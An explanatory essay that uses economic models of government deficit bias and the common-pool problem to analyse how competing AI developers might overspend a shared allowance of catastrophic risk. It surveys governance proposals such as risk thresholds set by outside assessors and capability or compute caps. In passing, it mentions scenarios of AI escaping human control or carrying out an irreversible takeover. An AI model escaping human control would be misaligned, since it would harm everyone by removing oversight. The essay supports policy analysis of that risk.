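# Deficit bias and the common-pool problem as a model for overspending a shared AI risk allowance

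## Public deficits and a shared allowance of AI risk

Deficit bias is a lasting tendency of governments to borrow more than would best serve their citizens over time. Economists attribute it mainly to the situation of decision-makers, who pay only part of the bill for what they spend, may soon be out of office, and keep putting off the restraint they planned. A similar worry applies to the companies and governments racing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by permanently escaping human control. If the world agreed on how much of that risk to accept in total, every developer would draw on the same limited allowance, much as ministries draw on one treasury, and each might use too much.

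### Why governments borrow

A government runs a deficit in a year when it spends more than it collects. Its debt is what it still owes from past borrowing. Deficits and interest add to the debt, and surpluses reduce it. Because a large economy can carry more debt than a small one, economists usually state debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year.

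On that measure, public debt is very high. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026), in *High Debt, Hard Choices*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) magazine, put it at 93.9% of world GDP in 2025 and on track to pass 100% by 2028, a level unprecedented in peacetime. In the United States, net interest payments rose from about 2% of GDP before the pandemic to 4.2% in 2025, more than the country spends on defence.

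A large debt doesn't prove bias, because borrowing is often the right thing to do. The most common argument for borrowing is tax smoothing. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and the resulting loss grows roughly with the square of the tax rate. Suppose a government needs 40% of national income this year, because of a war, and 30% next year. If it taxes 40% and then 30%, the loss is proportional to 40² + 30² = 2,500. If it taxes 35% in both years and borrows the missing 5% in the first, the loss is proportional to 35² + 35² = 2,450, ignoring interest. The advantage of the steady rate grows with the size of the shock.

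Wars and crises fit this account well. Yared (2019) notes in *Rising Government Debt* that US debt rose from 64% of GDP in 2007 to 90% in 2010, when the financial crisis cut revenue and strengthened the case for stimulus. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had already increased borrowing, as US military spending rose from 2.9% of GDP in 2000 to 3.8% in 2007. But these shocks are temporary, and debt in the advanced economies has trended upward since the mid-1970s.

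The cost of an ageing population did rise steadily over those decades, but tax smoothing calls for a surplus before an expected rise in spending. If the government in the example instead needs 30% this year and knows it will need 40% next year, the best tax rate is still 35% in both years. It now collects more than it spends in the first year, and should use the difference to pay down debt. Governments had plenty of warning. In the 22 advanced economies that Yared compares, the share of people aged 65 and over doubled, from 9.3% in 1960 to 18.5% in 2015. Official US forecasts predicted the growth in spending on programmes such as pensions and health care, and on average overestimated it.

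The governments borrowed anyway, and those whose populations aged more tended to borrow more. Across the 22 countries, each percentage-point increase in the elderly share between 1980 and 2015 was associated with a rise in debt of about 12 percentage points of GDP. Japan, for example, aged faster than Canada and borrowed more. The sample is small and the correlation does not identify a cause, but it is positive, whereas tax smoothing would call for a negative one.

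Yared also considers and rejects two less familiar defences of the trend. The first is that government bonds give savers a safe asset and can ease credit for people who cannot borrow on good terms, which could justify issuing more when private credit is tight. But private credit mostly became easier from 1980 to 2007. The second is that public debt can help an economy that has built up too much capital, but economists have found no sign of such an excess in the advanced economies since the Second World War. Yared concludes that political forces explain the rise. Because this argument works by elimination, it supports the existence of a bias better than it supports any particular explanation of its source.

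### The arithmetic of a risk allowance

A risk allowance is an agreed limit on the total probability of an AI catastrophe from all developers together over a stated period, such as 1% over ten years. How fast the developers use it up depends on the hazard each one creates, which is the chance per month or year that it causes a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet.

Hazards add up, both across developers and over time. If *n* developers run constant hazards h₁, h₂ and so on for *T* years, the accumulated hazard is

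H = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) × T

To turn this into a probability, cut the period into many short steps. The chance of getting through one step safely is 1 minus the small hazard of that step. Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives e^(−H) as the chance of getting through the whole period, so the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

When H is small, P is almost the same number. At larger values P falls behind, since it can never exceed 1.

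Suppose five developers each run a hazard of 0.1% a year, against a shared ceiling of 1% over ten years. Any one of them alone would stay just inside the ceiling. Together they run 0.5% a year and reach it after two years. After ten years, H is 0.05 and P is about 4.9%, nearly five times the ceiling. To stay within the ceiling for ten years, each developer would have to cut its hazard to about 0.02% a year. If only one developer stopped work, the other four would still reach the ceiling after two and a half years, and P would be about 3.9% after ten. The developer that stopped would have given up its whole business to lower the total by about one percentage point.

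Nobody can estimate these hazards from a long record of past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. The hazards may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case each of the five developers runs a hazard of 1% a year, and a 90% chance that there is no danger at all. The average hazard at the start is still 0.1% a year per developer, but the ten-year probability falls from 4.9% to 3.9% because the danger is concentrated in the bad case. Uncertainty of this kind changes the size of the overspending but does not remove it, since 3.9% is still almost four times the ceiling.

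### What exists, and what people have proposed

No law or treaty sets a binding risk allowance for AI, meaning a maximum probability of catastrophe that developers collectively must not exceed. In nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, by contrast, government agencies commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products are safe enough, according to the think tank CFG.

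AI companies have mostly written their own rules. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs its risks. Even a framework that met every criterion would cover only one company. In its account of a 2025 Oxford meeting on risk tiers, AIGI (2025) observed that scholars tend to study the procedures of single companies, while society accepts the risk from all of them collectively.

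The nearest thing to an allowance is in Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the group's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Under the deal described in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, each country audits the other's data centres, and both raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. Regulators and independent risk assessors argue over which lines of research are too dangerous to allow.

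The AI Futures Project soon made the assessors' task quantitative in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for US regulation. Under its strongest option, the government mandates a set of outside assessors and gives them the same access as an employee at each leading AI company. Each assessor estimates the existential risk (the chance of human extinction or of people permanently losing power to AI) that a company will create over a specific future period. The company's official figure is a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company. The government requires every company to keep its figure below a threshold, such as 1% a month.

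That example is based on a case in which the authors imagine AI going, in 18 months at full speed, from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. They suppose that this would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that their regime could reduce the chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. For three companies, they calculate that the 40% risk corresponds to an average of roughly 1% per company per month. The formula above gives nearly the same total risk if the regime also lasts 18 months: 3 × 18 × 0.01 = 0.54, and 1 − e^(−0.54) is about 42%.

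The AI Futures Project concedes that this threshold is enormously high. For comparison, the US aviation regulator tolerates at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group also expects companies to press the assessors for lenient estimates, and it would consider relaxing the threshold if China sped up. Another weakness is that the cap applies to each company separately, so the total risk depends on how many companies there are and how long they take. A fourth company at the same 1% a month would raise the total from 42% to 51% without anyone breaking the rule. If the companies instead shared a fixed allowance, a new company would reduce the share available to the others.

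Someone would also have to set the total allowance and hold rival governments to it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains no procedure for this. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about a promising but risky technique, their leaders bargain and threaten until they settle on a ban. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better structure. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

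The other proposal comes from inside the industry, from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI. On 30 November 2026 they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also praise competition for driving progress and giving people choice. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the statement's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman want the AI companies to agree on these limits among themselves.

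They point to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it as a shared metric for the industry a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Downes dismisses the plan as a fancy way of having no limits. Whether that is fair depends on who judges the safeguards. If every developer judges its own, developers will move the limits whenever they want.

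Altman and Brockman would limit capability, which is one source of the danger, but would not cap the probability of a catastrophe itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a newer plan by Larsen and Dean (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, does not cap that probability either. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to making their models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress, by a year. An auditor can check computing power far more easily than a probability of extinction, but two companies with equal computing power, or equally capable models, may be running very different risks.

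### Who spends and who pays

If deficit bias is to serve as a model for AI risk, each role in the story of public debt needs a counterpart.

| Role | Public deficit | Shared risk allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Spender | A ministry, legislator or government in office | An AI developer, or a government that backs one |
| Benefit | Spending or lower taxes now, for the spender's own supporters | Revenue, market position or a national lead |
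| Bill | Higher taxes or less spending later, with interest | A higher probability of catastrophe, and less of the allowance left |
| Payer | All taxpayers, including future ones | Everyone a catastrophe would harm, including the developer and its rivals |
| Successor | The next government, which inherits the debt | Later managers, developers and governments, who inherit what remains of the allowance |

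The analogy with public deficits is weakest on how visible the consequences are and who bears them. A government that borrows knows roughly what it will owe, and its creditors will remind it. A developer that uses up a tenth of the world's risk allowance will most likely see nothing happen, and its successors may mistake a lucky year for a safe one. A finance minister can also leave the debt to someone else, whereas the head of an AI company would probably die in an extinction-level catastrophe and so has a personal reason to be careful that the minister lacks.

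Views differ on whether AI developers and governments that race each other would overspend a shared allowance of catastrophic risk for the same reasons that governments borrow too much. One view is that they would, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Another is that the cause is the prize for leading, which would drive developers to take risks even if they bore all of the danger. A third is that the racers have reason to slow down if the danger threatens them too.

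## Why sharing the bill leads governments to overspend

The idea that people are careless with a shared danger resembles an older one about public budgets. Von Hagen and Harden (1995) point out in *Budget Processes and Commitment to Fiscal Discipline* that few taxes pay for one specific purpose. Most go into a general fund, while the spending they finance usually benefits a particular group, such as farmers or the residents of one region. Each group therefore has reason to ask for more than it would buy with its own money. Economists call this a common-pool problem, meaning overuse that arises when each user gets the full benefit of what it takes but bears only a share of the cost.

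Those who gain from a programme also have a stronger reason to fight for it than those who pay. *The Motives to Borrow* (Fatás, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) suggests this may explain why governments find spending so hard to cut. Almost 90% of the plans by European Union (EU) countries to reduce their deficits included large spending cuts, but many of those cuts never happened.

### Five districts and one treasury

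The classic version of the argument is in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, which Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen published in 1981. Suppose a country has *n* districts. Each chooses how much to spend, *g*, on local projects that benefit only its own residents. National taxes cover the whole bill, and every district pays an equal share. If *b*(*g*) is the benefit a district gets from its own projects, district *i* ends up with

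b(gᵢ) − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

One more unit of local spending costs the district only 1/*n*, so the district keeps spending until the benefit of the last unit has fallen to 1/*n*. The country as a whole pays the full unit, so it would do best if every district stopped when the benefit of the last unit had fallen to 1.

Suppose five districts split their total bill equally, and each gets a benefit of 10 ln *g* from spending *g* on itself. The natural logarithm (ln) makes each further unit worth less than the one before, and the benefit of the last unit is 10/*g*. Each district pays only a fifth of the cost of its own spending, so it spends until 10/*g* = 1/5, which gives 50. The best amount for the group is 10, where the benefit of the last unit equals its full cost (10/*g* = 1). When every district spends 50, each gets a benefit of 39.1 and pays 50 in tax, a net loss of 10.9. If every district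 spent 10, each would get a benefit of 23.0 and pay 10 in tax, a net gain of 13.0.

The districts can understand all of this and still overspend. Suppose they have agreed to spend 10 each, and one of them breaks the agreement and spends 50. Total spending rises from 50 to 90, and each district's tax bill rises from 10 to 18. The net gain of the district that broke the agreement rises from 13.0 to 21.1, while that of each other district falls from 13.0 to 5.0. It gains about 8, and the other four lose 32 in total. If the other four are spending 50 each, a district that cuts its own spending from 50 to 10 increases its net loss from 10.9 to 19.0. Whatever the others do, each district does best by spending 50.

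In this example, each district's spending grows in proportion to the number of districts, so ten districts would each spend 100, ten times the best amount. Economists have since tested on real governments the general prediction that spending rises with the number of sharers. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the benefits of extra spending run out. A district that needs only one bridge won't build five just because other districts share the cost.

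### Why the groups borrow

The example explains overspending but not debt, because the districts spend 250 in total and pay 250 in tax. Fatás and colleagues make the same point about common pools in general, noting that higher taxes could match the extra spending and keep the budget balanced. Explaining a deficit also requires a reason for groups to take money early.

In *Debts and Deficits with Fragmented Fiscal Policymaking*, Velasco treats the government's resources as common property from which interest groups pay for whatever they prefer. If one group holds back, another can take the money, so each group draws early. The government runs deficits even when it has no shock to smooth, and in the long run its debt tends to be too high. Groups may receive generous payments in the early years and face heavy taxes later.

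*A Common Pool Theory of Deficit Bias Correction* (Krogstrup and Wyplosz, 2006) reduces this to two periods, which makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Suppose five groups each have an income of 1 in each period, and the government can borrow at zero interest. The groups value both periods equally, and the value of spending is logarithmic, as before. The best plan is to borrow nothing, so each group spends 1 in each period.

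Now let each group decide how much the government pays it in the first period, with everyone sharing the repayment in the second. A unit drawn today costs the group only a fifth of a unit tomorrow. Each group therefore draws until it can spend five times as much in the first period as in the second. It ends up with 1.67 and then 0.33. The government has borrowed 3.33, two-thirds of the most it could ever collect in the second period. With *n* groups, the debt as a share of that maximum is

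(n − 1) / (n + 1)

A single group would borrow nothing, two would borrow a third of the maximum, and a very large number would borrow nearly all of it. Everyone in this model expects the debt to be repaid and knows who will repay it. The groups care about both periods equally, but they behave as if they were impatient.

### Windfalls that make a country poorer

Competition for shared money can even make a windfall harmful. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) models a country with weak legal and political institutions, where several powerful groups can all draw on the economy's capital through the budget. When the country receives a windfall, such as a jump in export prices, the groups raise their demands by more than the windfall, and growth slows.

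A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose capital in the shared economy earns 8% a year, and each group can move capital somewhere safe from the others, where it earns 2%. Capital a group leaves in the shared economy earns it 8% minus what the other groups take. With three groups, leaving capital in and moving it out are equally good when each group takes 3% of the shared capital a year, since the other two then take 6% and leave a return of 2%. Together the three take 9% while the shared capital earns 8%, so it shrinks by 1% a year.

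If a boom then raises the return from 8% to 10%, each of the three parties takes 4% of the shared capital a year in equilibrium, up from 3%. Their total take rises by three percentage points to 12%, more than the two-point rise in the return, so the capital now shrinks by 2% a year.

This problem is less severe when there are more groups. With six groups, the same calculation gives a total of 7.2% taken before the boom and 9.6% after it, so the shared capital grows in both cases. Lane and Tornell likewise find that spreading power more widely leads to faster growth and a milder response to shocks. In the five-district example, by contrast, every additional district makes overspending worse. The severity of overspending therefore depends on what the spenders can do with the money they take and how each responds to the others, as well as on how many there are.

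Strulik (2012), in *The voracity effect revisited*, raises a more basic objection. He shows that the groups in this kind of model could also settle on an outcome in which nobody moves capital into the safe but less productive sector, and that everyone would be better off. This requires that people are not very willing to shift consumption between years in response to higher returns, a condition he considers mild. The voracity result then depends on the groups ending up in the worse of two outcomes.

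### When other countries share the bill too

A government's debt can also be costly for people abroad. In a currency union, one member's borrowing may raise interest rates for the others, and they may have to rescue it if it comes close to default. Krogstrup and Wyplosz see no consensus on how strong these effects are or which matters most, so they simply assume that each country expects to pass a share *s* of its debt to the other. Their model has two identical countries, each with its own interest groups competing for public money, so there is a common-pool problem within each country and another between them.

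The finance ministers in the model can also invest, for example in infrastructure that raises later tax revenue. Some borrowing is therefore justified, and a ban on deficits would do harm. But each minister invests too much, because the other country pays part of the bill. If *s* is 20%, the minister keeps investing until the last unit invested brings back only 0.8 of a unit.

Without this investment, the debt as a share of the most a country can collect in one period is

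(n − (1 − s)) / (n + (1 − s))

This comes to 72% with five groups and *s* at 20%, compared with 67% if each country had to repay all of its own debt. With a single group and the same *s*, it would be only 11%. In this example, most of the problem arises within countries. Krogstrup and Wyplosz also find it very plausible that competition between domestic groups causes deficits, and doubt that the effect between countries is as large.

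They also compare several remedies. The textbook answer to a cost that falls on others is a tax that makes the spender pay it, and here two such taxes are needed. The first is a tax on each country's whole deficit at a rate of *s*/(1 − *s*), or 25% in the example, with the proceeds going to the other country. The second applies only to payments to interest groups, at a rate of *n* − 1. With five groups that rate is 400%, which raises the price each group faces from a fifth of a unit to a whole unit.

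This pair of taxes solves the problem completely in theory, but no international authority can tax sovereign governments in this way. A country could try to tax its own interest groups, but groups powerful enough to control the finance minister would hardly allow it. Krogstrup and Wyplosz remark that to expect otherwise is to assume the problem away.

Another remedy is to delegate the whole budget to someone who cares about the entire country, such as a powerful finance minister or an independent council. This ends the competition between domestic groups. But a council that serves only its own country will still borrow too much, because it expects foreigners to pay part of the debt. In the example without investment, it would borrow 11% of the maximum.

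A common ceiling on deficits that binds both countries prevents either from pushing extra debt onto the other. Its effect within each country depends on whether the interest groups or the finance minister act first. If the groups claim their payments before the minister decides on investment, the minister can invest only what is left, so the ceiling reduces useful investment and, with enough groups, can eliminate it. If the minister can commit to the right amount of investment first, the groups have to accept what remains under the ceiling, and a well-chosen ceiling produces the best possible outcome for both countries.

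Exempting investment from the ceiling would restrain the interest groups, but each country would still invest too much at the other's expense. In a later version, *A common pool theory of supranational deficit ceilings* (2010), Wyplosz and Krogstrup again find that an international ceiling works better than similar national arrangements, but cannot fully remove the bias unless domestic institutions protect productive spending.

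The common ceiling works largely because the two countries are assumed to be identical. If one country would borrow much less than the other anyway, a limit loose enough for the heavier borrower has no effect on the other. Separate limits don't solve this, because the country with the larger deficit could still expect to pass some of its debt to its neighbour.

### The conditions the argument needs

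Spenders overspend in this way only when they decide independently, keep the benefits to themselves, share the cost, and face no binding limit on the total. Changing any of these conditions in the five-district example changes the result.

If the districts chose all five budgets together, they would count the whole cost and spend 10 each. They would also spend 10 each if each paid for its own projects. The same would happen if the benefits spread as widely as the costs, because a district that gets a fifth of a project's benefit and pays a fifth of the bill has no reason to make the project too large. A firm limit of 50 on total spending would also prevent the excess, although the districts would still fight over how to divide the money.

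Real governments often depart from these conditions, and critics of the common-pool account reasonably ask why politicians who lose so much from overspending wouldn't organise to stop it. Political parties are one way to do so. Suppose three of the five districts belong to a party that sets their budgets jointly. The party bears three-fifths of the cost of anything its members spend, so it chooses 16.7 for each of them instead of 50. Total spending falls from 250 to 150, and each member's loss falls from 10.9 to 1.9.

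The two districts outside the party benefit even more. Each still spends 50 and now has a net gain of 9.1. The party's own members also have a reason to rebel, since any one of them could still do better by spending 50. Von Hagen and Harden expect party discipline to reduce overspending in parliament, but probably not to eliminate it.

Repeated bargaining can be more effective. The districts will meet again next year, so they can agree to spend 10 each and threaten to return to 50 for good if anyone cheats. A district that cheats gains 8.1 this year and loses 23.9 every year after. It will keep the agreement if it gives each year at least about a quarter of the weight it gives the year before. Most governments are surely more patient than that, if they expect to stay in power long enough to benefit.

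In this example, cooperation becomes easier as the number of districts grows. With two districts, each must give next year at least 39% of the weight it gives this year for cooperation to last. With ten, the minimum falls to 17%, because a collapse of the agreement is much worse when more districts share the bill. *Social Fractionalization, Endogenous Property Rights, and Economic Development* (Lindner and Strulik, 2004) finds a related pattern in a model of economic growth, where threats of this kind sustain cooperation in a society that is homogeneous or split into very many groups, but can fail when there are a few groups of equal size.

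But the threat works only if the districts can tell who cheated and are willing to carry it out. Ending the agreement would hurt the honest districts as much as the cheat, so after a violation they would all prefer to forgive and start again. If everyone expects that, the threat no longer deters cheating.

### What a finance minister can do

The most direct answer to the common-pool problem is to make a finance minister responsible for the whole budget. With no department to enlarge, the finance minister should count the full cost of every proposal. Von Hagen and Harden agree that this can work, but argue that it depends on the government's budget procedure. A finance minister who only adds up the other ministers' requests does not reduce overspending.

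In the model, each of *n* spending ministers has a policy target, *x*\*. Falling short of the target does political damage, weighted by α. Taxes do damage that grows with the square of the total budget, weighted by *m*. Each unit of budget a minister controls also brings political support and prestige, valued at γ. The finance minister's power over the process, β, runs from 0 to 1. The last column below gives the total budget for five ministers with *x*\* = 10, α = 5, *m* = 1, γ = 10 and β = 0.5.

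| How the government sets its budget | Total budget | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses what is best for the government as a whole | nαx\* / (α + nm) | 25 |
| It accepts each minister's separate bid | n(αx\* + γ) / (α + m) | 50 |
| Ministers negotiate binding limits on one another | n(αx\* + γ) / (α + nm) | 30 |
| A finance minister with some power shapes the result | n(αx\* + (1 − β)γ) / (α + nm) | 27.5 |

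When ministers bid separately, the budget doubles. Negotiation removes most of the excess because each minister must consider what a larger budget costs the others. Some excess remains because every minister gains privately from having more to spend, and their agreement reflects that. Only someone without this private gain will push the total lower, and only as far as the rules of the budget process allow.

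Letting the prime minister dictate every budget is an imperfect solution because spending ministers know more than anyone else about what the public wants from their departments and how much it costs to provide. They have an incentive to exaggerate both, but a prime minister who ignored them to avoid the exaggeration would also lose the information.

The rules also have to hold at every stage of the budget process. Strict limits in the cabinet achieve little if parliament can add whatever it likes, or if ministers can overspend once the year has begun. Von Hagen therefore scored the whole process in each of the 12 countries then in the EU. A country scored well if it had a powerful prime minister or finance minister, or set binding targets early on, and if it then limited parliamentary amendments and later changes. In 1986–90 the three highest-scoring countries had average deficits of 1.2%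 of GDP and average debts of 43%, compared with 11.2% and 100% for the three lowest.

These differences are large, but the comparison covers only six countries and cannot show that the procedures caused them. A country whose voters dislike debt may both adopt strict procedures and borrow less. Across all 12 countries, the score accounted for about a third of the variation in deficits.

Von Hagen and Harden also found that the governments that kept spending and deficits under control in the 1970s and 1980s had used different methods. Britain, France and Germany relied on powerful individuals in the budget process, while Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg used negotiated targets. Von Hagen and Harden suggest that a large administration is harder to check against numerical targets, so it needs someone who constantly monitors departments and bargains with them.

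Not every government can rely on a powerful finance minister, however. Fatás and colleagues note that concentrating budget power in the finance ministry somewhat weakens democratic accountability. Krogstrup and Wyplosz add that finance ministers may also be partly influenced by interest groups. In a coalition, the other parties have little reason to let one party's minister dominate them. Von Hagen and Harden therefore expect coalitions to do better with negotiated targets, which lead the parties to consider the cost they impose on one another, although each minister still gains privately from spending.

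## Why short terms of office and time inconsistency lead governments to borrow

A finance minister who can overrule every ministry could end the competition for shared money, but would still have a reason to borrow if the government might lose the next election. The borrowed money pays for the present government's projects, and whoever wins the election has to repay it. Political turnover, when people with different spending priorities take office, can therefore cause deficits even if one person controls the whole budget.

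### Leaving the bill to a rival

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini (1990), is the best-known version of this argument. In a simple example, two parties compete for office over two periods. The government collects revenue of 1 in each period and can borrow at zero interest. If the party in office borrows *b*, it has 1 + *b* to spend now, and the winner of the next election will have 1 − *b*. The value of spending is logarithmic, as in the earlier examples, and the party in office expects to win re-election with probability *p*.

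The model assumes that each party values only its own projects. A party that loses gets nothing from its rival's spending, so it doesn't care how much money the rival has left. It therefore chooses *b* to maximise

ln(1 + b) + p × ln(1 − b)

One more unit of borrowing is worth 1/(1 + *b*) today and costs *p*/(1 − *b*) in expected value tomorrow. The party stops when the two are equal, which gives

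b = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

A party that is certain to win borrows nothing. A party with an even chance of winning borrows a third of a period's revenue, and one with a 25% chance borrows 60%.

At even odds, the party in office gains 0.085 from this borrowing, on the logarithmic scale, and its rival loses 0.203. If the parties could make a deal before either knew who would govern first, both would choose a balanced budget, because each loses an average of 0.059 from borrowing. But whichever party then took office would want to break the deal.

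The formula is the same as for *n* groups that share a treasury, with *p*, the party's chance of re-election, in place of 1/*n*. A party with a one-in-five chance of re-election borrows two-thirds of the next period's revenue, just as five competing groups do. Each group is certain to pay a fifth of the bill, while the party has a one-in-five chance of bearing the whole loss.

Assuming that parties care only about their own projects is strong, since supporters of both sides use the same roads and hospitals. Suppose instead that a party values its rival's spending half as much as its own. With even odds of re-election, it gives second-period spending a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and borrowing falls from 33% of revenue to 14%. If it valued both kinds of spending equally, it wouldn't borrow at all. Turnover therefore causes deficits only if the parties also disagree about how to spend the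 money. Yared adds that the bias is worse when holding office brings large private benefits, or when more parties compete for power.

Parties may also disagree about how much to spend. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, modelled a government that wants low public spending and knows that a bigger spender will replace it. It can make its successor spend less by leaving a debt.

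Suppose the successor gets a benefit of 4 ln *g* from spending *g*, and taxes do damage equal to half the square of the amount raised. With no inherited debt, the successor raises 2 in tax and spends all of it. If it inherits a debt of 3, it raises 4 and spends only 1. A conservative who values spending at ln *g* would spend 1 with no debt, so the debt brings spending to the level the conservative wanted, but it also doubles the successor's taxes.

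Persson and Svensson find that a conservative government borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power, provided it is more "stubborn" than its successor. Roughly, a stubborn government cares enough about its preferred level of spending to insist on it even when that makes taxes more uneven over time.

By the same reasoning, a big-spending government that expects a thrifty successor has a motive to leave less debt, since the successor would otherwise cut spending even more. Disagreement about how much to spend therefore leads some governments to borrow more and others to borrow less, whereas disagreement about what to spend it on leads every government to borrow. Disagreement about what to spend on is the more natural explanation for debts that have risen under both thrifty and big-spending governments.

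Voters can face the same problem as parties. Today's majority may want to spend on schools and suspect that a future majority will prefer to spend on the army. In *Voting on the Budget Deficit* (Tabellini and Alesina, 1988), the majority runs a deficit because it cannot bind later majorities, even though it knows that someone will have to repay the debt.

### Spending to win votes

In these models the government responds to a fixed chance of re-election, but governments also spend money to improve their chances. Kenneth Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) explains why this might work even on sensible voters. A government knows how competent it is before voters do, and voters notice lower taxes and new services sooner than they notice neglected investment. A competent government can therefore show its competence before an election by providing more of what voters can see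 than a less competent one could provide without neglecting too much investment.

This model predicts a temporary distortion around elections, which need not leave a lasting debt. It also differs from the turnover model in which governments have the strongest incentive to overspend. In the turnover model, a government that is certain to lose has the strongest incentive, because it would be spending its successor's money. Here, that government has no incentive because it gains nothing from impressing voters.

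Governments may also borrow because voters misjudge what it will cost them. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner made this argument in *Democracy in Deficit* (1977), and economists call the misjudgment fiscal illusion. Voters feel taxes immediately, whereas a deficit funds services now and leaves the taxes for some unknown date. Voters who overlook those later taxes will reward politicians who borrow.

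Yared objects that people under fiscal illusion would see no need for rules that limit borrowing, yet 92 countries had such rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990. He also doubts that differences in voters' errors, if anyone could measure them, would match the pattern of debt across countries and over time. The first objection is not decisive, because voters who ignore ordinary deficits may still learn from a debt crisis and demand a rule. But fiscal illusion, unlike the turnover model, requires voters to keep making the same mistake for decades.

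### Plans that governments stop wanting to carry out

Parties that would agree to a balanced budget before an election but abandon it afterwards have a time inconsistency problem. Their plan is best when they make it, but the winner no longer wants to carry it out.

The classic account of time inconsistency is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. It shows that even a government that wants only what is best for its citizens can have reason to abandon its announced plans. In one example, the best outcome is for nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it won't build dams there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build anyway and the government then builds the dams.

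A government wants lenders to believe that it will repay in full, but once it has the money, it may prefer to default or let inflation erode the debt. This temptation alone doesn't explain a lasting deficit bias. Yared notes that a well-meaning government that cannot commit to repaying in full may end up with either too much debt or too little.

The political explanations add present bias, meaning that the government gives the present extra weight against all later dates, beyond ordinary discounting. Let δ be the ordinary discount factor, the weight each year gets relative to the year before. Let β be a number below 1 that reduces the weight of everything after the current year. The government then gives this year, next year and the year after the weights

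1, βδ, βδ²

Today, the government gives the year after next δ times the weight of next year, because β reduces both equally. When next year arrives, that year has a weight of 1 and the following one has a weight of only βδ, so the government is less patient about the same two years than it had planned to be.

Suppose β is 0.7, δ is 1, and a spending cut causes 6 units of political pain now and brings 8 units of benefit a year later. If the government plans the cut for next year, it discounts both the pain and the benefit, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = +1.4. When next year comes, it discounts only the benefit, so the cut is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4. The government then postpones the cut for another year, which again looks worth +1.4. The same thing happens every year, so the cut never takes place.

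With a cost of 6, the government carries out any cut that yields more than about 8.6, but it keeps planning and postponing cuts that yield between 6 and 8.6. If it could pass a law today that forced it to make one of these postponed cuts next year, it would.

Turnover can make a party time-inconsistent even if nobody in it is impatient, but only if the party can return after losing office. Suppose a party has the same chance *p* of being in office in every future year, whether or not it wins the next election. It then gives the years the weights 1, *p*δ, *p*δ² and so on, which is present bias with β equal to *p*. If a party that lost office could never return, its chance of still governing would shrink every year, and the weights would be 1, *p*δ, *p*²δ² and so on. Such a party is impatient, but it never wants to change its plan, because it always values each year at *p*δ times the year before.

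β can therefore stand for several different causes. A β of 0.5 may describe a party with even odds of re-election or a treasury that two groups share, and in the two-period case both lead to borrowing of (1 − β)/(1 + β), or a third of revenue. This makes present bias a convenient assumption for comparing limits on borrowing, but it hides differences that matter for other remedies. Longer terms of office would help in the first case and do nothing in the second.

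### How patient people form an impatient group

A group can become present-biased simply because its members differ in patience. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a general version of this result in two papers, the second being *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015). According to Yared's summary, whenever members differ in patience, any method of combining their preferences must be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous wishes and doesn't let one person decide everything. If the method also adds up the value of each period separately, it must produce present bias.

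Averaging two voters' preferences shows why. One voter values each year at 0.9 times the year before and the other at 0.5 times, so each is consistent over time.

| | This year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient voter | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Impatient voter | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The two voters' average discount factor falls by 30% in the first year, to 0.70, and by 24% in the second, to 0.53. The impatient voter hardly cares about distant years, so the patient voter's opinion dominates plans for those years. Suppose a project costs 100 next year and returns 138 the year after. Seen from today, it is worth 0.53 × 138 − 0.70 × 100, or about +3. When next year arrives, the two voters again have equal influence over the present, and the project is worth 0.70 × 138 − 100, or about −3.

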